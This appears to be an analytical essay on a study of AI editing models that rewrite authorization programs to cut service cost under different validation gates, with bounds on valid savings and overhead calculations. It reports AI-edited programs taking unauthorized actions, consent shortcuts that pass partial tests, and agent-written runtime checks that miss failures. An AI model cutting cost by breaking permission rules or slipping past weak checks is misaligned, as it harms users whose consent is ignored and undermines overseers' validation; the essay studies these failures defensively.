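The main experiment has 288 blocks, one for each combination of four task families, three editing models (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder), two prices for looking up a version number, and 12 random seeds. Within a block, every arm starts from the same founder and runs the same workload.

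| Task family | What the program must respect | Main prices in service units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | Permission is current and nobody has revoked the session | Check 10, read 1 |
| Filesystem | The file really lies inside the authorized folder | Resolve the path 8, test the location 3, write 1 |
| Tool approval | The approval covers this tool, amount, number of uses and time | Check 12, execute 1 |
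| User consent | The user's agreement still covers this action | Ask 12, execute 1 |

Each block has 72 tests, and each test is a sequence of requests mixed with events such as a revocation. The 24 public tests determine which programs pass and provide feedback to the editing model. Another 24 audit tests help to choose a fallback program. The last 24 are hidden tests, used only to measure the result. The test environment independently determines which actions are permitted and logs every protected action, so a violation still gets recorded even if a program leaves it out of its output.

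In the two arms that matter most here, the editing model is asked to lower service cost under the same authorization rules. The gate in the late-validation arm uses only 12 of the 24 public tests for the first three generations and all 24 from generation 4. The gate in the full-validation arm uses all 24 from the start.

| Arm | Average saving | Unsafe final programs | Safe but incorrect | Fully correct, of 288 |
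| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late validation | 60.9% | 65 | 30 | 193 |
| Late validation, always editing the founder | 47.9% | 10 | 9 | 269 |
| Execution guard, which blocks unauthorized actions as they run | 47.9% | 0 | 35 | 253 |
| Validated rollback to an earlier program that passes current tests | 43.5% | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| Full validation from the start | 43.4% | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| Full validation and rollback | 42.8% | 0 | 0 | 288 |

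The execution guard shows why Zhang and colleagues count violations and completed work separately. It prevented every unauthorized action, so it would look as good as full validation if only violations were counted. But 35 of its final programs still got permitted work wrong, because the guard can block actions but can't restore abilities a program has lost.

In two further arms, the editing model had instructions to make the code clearer and not to optimize cost. One of these arms still ended with 43 unsafe programs, so pressure to cut cost doesn't explain all the violations.

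### The baseline already has most of the constraint

The late-validation arm serves as the baseline, but it is still constrained, with the same gate as the full-validation arm for nine of the 12 generations. The comparison therefore measures the effect of three generations of stricter testing and its later consequences. An arm without authorization tests might have saved more and would probably have ended with more violations.

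After nine generations of full testing, 65 programs were still unsafe because the keep rule leaves a failing program running if no replacement passes. In one Devstral history, a program with a consent error took over in generation 3. It reduced service cost from 1,584 to 396 units, a saving of 75%, and took 15 unauthorized actions in the 24 hidden tests. From generation 4, every candidate failed the full gate, so the faulty program stayed in use until the end.

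The 12 early tests covered basic behaviour, repetition, denial and scope, but not state updates, transferred permissions, boundary values or the order of events. A program that reuses an old permission is most likely to fail in some of the untested categories, so it could pass the early gate every time.

### The gap in usable savings could go either way

The raw outcome gap of 60.9 − 43.4 = 17.5 points includes savings from 95 programs that broke the rules or did their work wrongly, so it doesn't measure the valid savings lost to stricter testing. Under the valid score, those programs count as zero savings, as if the operator had kept running the founder.

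Zhang and colleagues don't give the average saving of those 95 programs, but the published averages put limits on the result. If that unknown average is m, then

valid saving = 60.9 − (95/288) × m.

If each incorrect program saved between 0 and 100%, the late-validation arm's valid saving is between 27.9% and 60.9%. The full-validation arm's valid saving is 43.4%, since all of its programs were correct. Late validation's valid saving minus full validation's is therefore between −15.5 and 17.5 points. This range is calculated from the published averages and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that no incorrect program had a negative saving relative to its founder.

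The gap changes sign when m is about 53%. If the incorrect programs saved more than that on average, full validation delivered more usable saving than late validation, and its overhead was negative.

Economists use the same reasoning when people drop out of a study. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) traces these worst-case limits, called Manski bounds, to work by Manski in 1989 and 1990. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies them to a survey of the value of people's production animals. It assigns nonrespondents $0 in one calculation and about $59,300, the highest value among respondents, in the other. These bounds are often wide, but they require no assumption about why the data are missing.

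Another published figure narrows the range for the authorization study. The 72 consent programs in the late-validation arm saved 62.2% on average, but only 24 of them were correct. Even if those 24 had saved 100%, they would account for only 33.3 of the 62.2 points. The incorrect programs must account for at least 28.9 points, which is 7.2 points of the average over all four families. This lowers the maximum valid saving to 53.7%. A similar calculation raises the minimum to 29.0%, so the valid gap lies between −14.4 and 10.3 points.

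Any further estimate requires a guess about what the 24 correct consent programs saved. If they saved 28.1%, the average for consent programs in the rollback arm, the 48 incorrect ones must have saved about 79%. The valid gap would then be negative as long as the other 47 incorrect programs saved more than about 26% on average. Thirty of those 47 are filesystem programs, and filesystem programs in the rollback arm saved 46.2%. A negative gap therefore seems more likely than a positive one, but determining the sign would require the saving and correctness of each block.

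### Why comparing only the correct programs is misleading

A simpler approach would be to drop the 95 incorrect programs and average the saving of the remaining 193. The trouble is that those 193 are not a fair sample of the tasks:

| Task family | Correct in the late-validation arm, of 72 | Average saving in the rollback arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | 69 | 78.0% |
| Tool approval | 58 | 21.7% |
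| Filesystem | 42 | 46.2% |
| User consent | 24 | 28.1% |

Nearly all the session programs remain after the selection, and session tasks offer by far the largest savings. Even if the correct programs in the late-validation arm saved exactly as much within each family as those in the rollback arm, their average saving would be 48.0%, against 43.5% for the rollback arm. That 4.5-point difference would come entirely from the different mix of families.

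Statisticians know this problem from medical trials in which some patients die before doctors can measure the outcome. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a hypothetical drug that raises quality of life from 700 to 900 for the 20% of patients who would survive with or without it. Another 40% survive only with the drug, at 600, and 20% survive only without it, at 800. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so comparing them shows a loss of 50 points. Yet the drug adds 200 points for the patients who would survive either way, the only ones whose two outcomes can be compared. Rubin calls leaving out the patients who died "simply wrong in general".

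Randomizing patients doesn't prevent this, because the selection happens after treatment. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) gives the general condition. If the treatment affects who remains in the comparison, and something else affects both who remains and the outcome, the groups will tend to differ even when the treatment has no effect on the outcome. In the authorization study, the task family is one such factor, and the editing model is probably another, since Devstral had 78 correct programs out of 96 in the late-validation arm and Qwen had 47.

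The same founder can go through both arms, unlike a patient, who can receive only one treatment. All 288 blocks ended correct under full validation, so both arms succeeded on exactly the 193 blocks that were correct under late validation. Comparing the arms on those 193 blocks removes the difference in task mix.

The comparison still ignores the 95 blocks where the early tests mattered most. Chance also affects which blocks are among the 193, because the editing models choose their words partly at random. If bold edits save more but fail more often, selecting the blocks where the late-validation arm succeeded also selects the runs where its editor happened to be cautious. The other arm's runs aren't selected this way. The valid score avoids both problems by keeping every block.

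### Do larger savings need violations?

The consent tasks give the strongest evidence that safer arms save less, though only for this task family and these three editing models. By generation 3, the late-validation arm saved an average of 70.6%, but only 11 of its 72 programs (15.3%) were safe. Once full testing began, its saving fell to 62.2% and the share of safe programs rose to 33.3%. The arm that always edited the founder ended with a 34.0% saving and 90.3% of its programs safe, while the rollback arm ended with a 28.1% saving and no violations.

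Zhang and colleagues found 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour in the late-validation arm's consent runs, and service cost fell at 60 of them. The cost then usually stayed the same because the keep rule kept running the same faulty program.

The figure of 60 out of 61 is weaker evidence than it looks. The loop selected programs for lower cost, so most of the changes it accepted would reduce cost whether or not they were safe. Judging whether cost reductions are dangerous also requires the number of reductions that caused no violation.

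A smaller set of runs tests this more directly by varying how the loop picks among the programs that pass. With six consent founders per editing model, Qwen ended with three unsafe final programs whether the loop picked the lowest-cost program or ignored cost. Over all 12 generations, Qwen had 57 unsafe selections when the loop selected for cost and 56 when it didn't. Six founders are too few to rule out a difference, but selecting for cost can't be the main source of Qwen's failures.

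In the same runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved 75.8% on consent and stayed correct throughout. The late-validation arm saved less on consent, and most of its programs there were unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol also saved 78.3% on tool approval without a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also saved 75.8% on consent, and all six of its final programs were correct, but four of the six runs were unsafe at some point before the end.

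The consent tasks allow large savings without violations, and the safe arms saved less partly because the three weaker editors could find fewer of those savings. In these runs, a stricter early gate would have had little to reject from GPT, so its overhead would probably have been close to zero. The overhead therefore depends on the editing model as well as the constraint.

GPT did less well when the rules changed. In another experiment, Qwen, Sonnet and GPT optimized two kinds of permission task under full validation for four generations. The researchers then introduced a dependency that no earlier test had covered. One version of this dependency was the delegated permission described above. Of GPT's 24 programs, 22 immediately became unsafe, because GPT had found a shortcut that worked only under the old rules. Qwen's programs stayed correct, while Sonnet's tended to miss permitted work.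 Validation therefore supports a saving only under the conditions that the tests cover.

### When the savings pay for the tests

The savings so far leave out the cost of validation. Zhang and colleagues add it by comparing the whole run with what the founder would have cost over the same period:

R(B) = average over blocks of [B × Σ C_g + Σ V_g] / (12 × B × C₀).

Here C_g is the service cost of one batch of work with the program selected in generation g, V_g is the cost of testing in that generation, and B is the number of batches each selected program handles before the next revision. A value below 1 means that the loop has saved more than its tests cost.

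The formula splits into a running cost that doesn't depend on B and a testing cost divided by B. The two published values for each arm are enough to recover both parts, which gives the calculated values in the first row:

| Batches per generation | Full validation | Validated rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (calculated) | About 3.0 | About 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.628 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 0.604 | 0.618 |

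With full validation, each generation's tests cost about as much as 2.4 batches of the founder's work. At one batch per generation, the operator would pay about three times what the founder costs. The loop breaks even at roughly 6 batches per generation, or roughly 8 with rollback. Beyond 100 batches per generation, the tests add little to the total cost.

The ratio covers all 12 generations, including early programs that had not yet achieved most of the savings, so it is higher than the 0.566 implied by the final saving of 43.4%.

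Both arms run tests, so most of this testing is not safety overhead in the comparison with late validation. Over 12 generations, the full-validation arm runs 288 public tests on each program slot (the current program and its two possible replacements), while the late-validation arm runs 252. If all tests use about the same resources, only an eighth of the full-validation arm's testing is extra. At 100 batches per generation, this extra testing adds about 0.003 to the ratio.

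The formula leaves out the editing model's compute. Each run requests 24 new programs from the model, with a limit of 4,096 or 6,144 output tokens each, and none of those tokens appear in R(B). Zhang and colleagues account for them separately and measure everything else in service units, not in money or time. Both arms request the same number of programs, so the omission affects the difference between them much less than it affects the break-even point. As an invented example, if the editing in each generation used as much compute as 40 founder batches, full validation would need about 107 batches per generation, instead of 6, to break even.

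The same calculation applies to any loop whose product is cheaper to run. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the term "break-even query volume" for the point where the savings cover the cost of the search. A loop that raises the success rate at equal or higher running cost has no saving to set against the search, so the paper recommends comparing it with simpler ways of using the same compute, such as making several attempts with the original agent.

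In one respect, R(B) may overstate the amount of testing, because it counts a fresh run of every required test even when the researchers' software reused an earlier result for an identical program. An operator could reuse results too, but only while the rules stay the same. In the experiment with changed permissions, some versions of the loop chose programs by their old scores, and 22 of 72 histories ended unsafe. Retesting programs before using them left all 72 histories fully correct on the main tests and kept an average saving of 36.4%. Retesting also raised the number of tests per history from 439 to about 541, an increase of 23%.

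The experiment compares only a few fixed levels of testing, so it can't show how overhead grows as the gate becomes stricter. Tang and colleagues ran their memory gate at many settings and plotted the gain from updates, the harm and the verification overhead together. They included rules that kept updates at random or kept none. A similar plot for the authorization programs could show whether, say, 18 early tests would have prevented most of the failures.

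### What shared starts and fixed candidates add

Two arms that begin with the same founder soon have different programs, and every difference between them after that has several causes. Zhang and colleagues separate some of these causes by starting new branches partway through a run.

In the consent results, always editing the founder ended with 56.9 points more safety than editing the current program (95% interval 45.8 to 68.1). But almost the same number of runs were unsafe at some point, 63 and 61 of 72. Editing the founder therefore didn't prevent failures. It seems to have made them easier to repair, though the programs that failed differed between the two arms.

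To check this, the researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and repaired each one in two ways, by editing the failed program and by editing the founder, with the same tests, feedback and keep rule. After six generations, 14 were still unsafe when the model edited the failed program, and only one when it edited the founder. No program did worse with the founder. With GPT and Sonnet as editors, at most one of the 42 programs was still unsafe under either method. Weaker models may have trouble correcting a mistake in the code they are given.

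A stricter design also holds the candidates constant. Two rules start from the same current program, the same two proposed replacements and the same test results, and differ only in which program runs if all three fail. All three failed in 6 of 42 cases with GPT as editor and 8 of 42 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the founder restored safety. Since nothing else differed, the choice of which program to run next must explain the difference in safety.

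Fixed candidates also let an experimenter try different numbers of tests without calling the editing model again. If a program fails f of the 24 public tests and the gate uses K of them at random, the program passes with probability

C(24 − f, K) / C(24, K),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. A program that fails three tests passes a 12-test gate about 11% of the time, and one that fails a single test passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues applied this to 432 recorded sets of candidates. Even with all 24 tests, the keep rule left 14 unsafe programs running, because more testing doesn't help when no candidate passes. Those 14 came from only three Qwen runs, so they are closer to three observations than to 14.

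This method can't measure safety overhead over a whole run, because a different choice in generation 5 would give the editing model a different program to work on in generation 6, and the recorded candidates don't include what it would have written. Going back to the founder, for instance, gives up the whole saving until a repair passes, and only a full run shows how long that takes. Comparing rules on the fixed candidates shows why one is safer than another, but measuring a rule's overhead requires branches that continue for many generations.

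### How far the numbers carry over

The editing model and the procedure for using it stay fixed in these experiments. A cheaper authorization program helps the model write the next one only by serving as a starting text, so delays can't compound as they would in a system that improves its own ability to improve. In such a system, stricter early testing could slow progress more, or it could slow progress less because the system would not build on faulty programs.

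The percentages also depend on the prices and founders that the researchers chose. When they lowered the price of asking for consent from 12 units to 3, GPT's saving fell from 75.8% to 53.3%, with no violations in either case. Half of the founders in the main experiment contain redundant checks, which any competent edit can remove. In a related experiment, the median saving was 47.9% relative to a redundant founder, but only 16.6% relative to a program that makes one proper check per request. A wasteful founder also makes the gap between two arms' savings look smaller. If the arms end at 50 and 60 units, their savings differ by 10 percentage points relative to a founder that costs 100 units, but by only 5 relative to one that costs 200.

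The tasks are small, with at most 33 requests in a test. Zhang and colleagues also tried the loop on airline and retail customer-service dialogues, where it could edit the agent's workflow notes and choose which parts of the conversation to keep. After six generations, the arm that edited the current version for efficiency used 4.5% fewer tokens, while the rollback arm used 4.3% more. Success rates fell by 1.9 and 2.8 points, respectively, and both intervals include zero. Savings of 40% or more may therefore be limited to programs in which one operation accounts for most of the cost.

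The main results also assume that the tests correctly identify what is permitted. Validators in other loops are less reliable. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards made the loop more cautious without making its judgements more accurate. They cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The validation results agreed with later performance on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time.

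Letting the system write its own checks may be even riskier. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs along with runtime checks meant to report failures. When the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five task domains, though the agents could usually repair a failure once alerted to it. A monitor built from records of normal runs caught most failures in three domains. The strongest agent also wrote much better checks after learning that nothing else would call it back to make repairs.

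Even a correct test suite can miss failures. The hidden tests in the main authorization experiment are new examples of the same eight categories as the public ones. In the experiments with changed permissions, Zhang and colleagues also wrote tests that combined events in new ways. Of 48 programs that passed the main tests after the loop had updated its scores, 43 were fully correct on the new combinations and three were unsafe. If the same share of the 288 full-validation programs failed such tests, their valid saving could be anywhere from 33.0% to 43.4%, instead of exactly 43.4%. The late-validation arm would need a similar correction.
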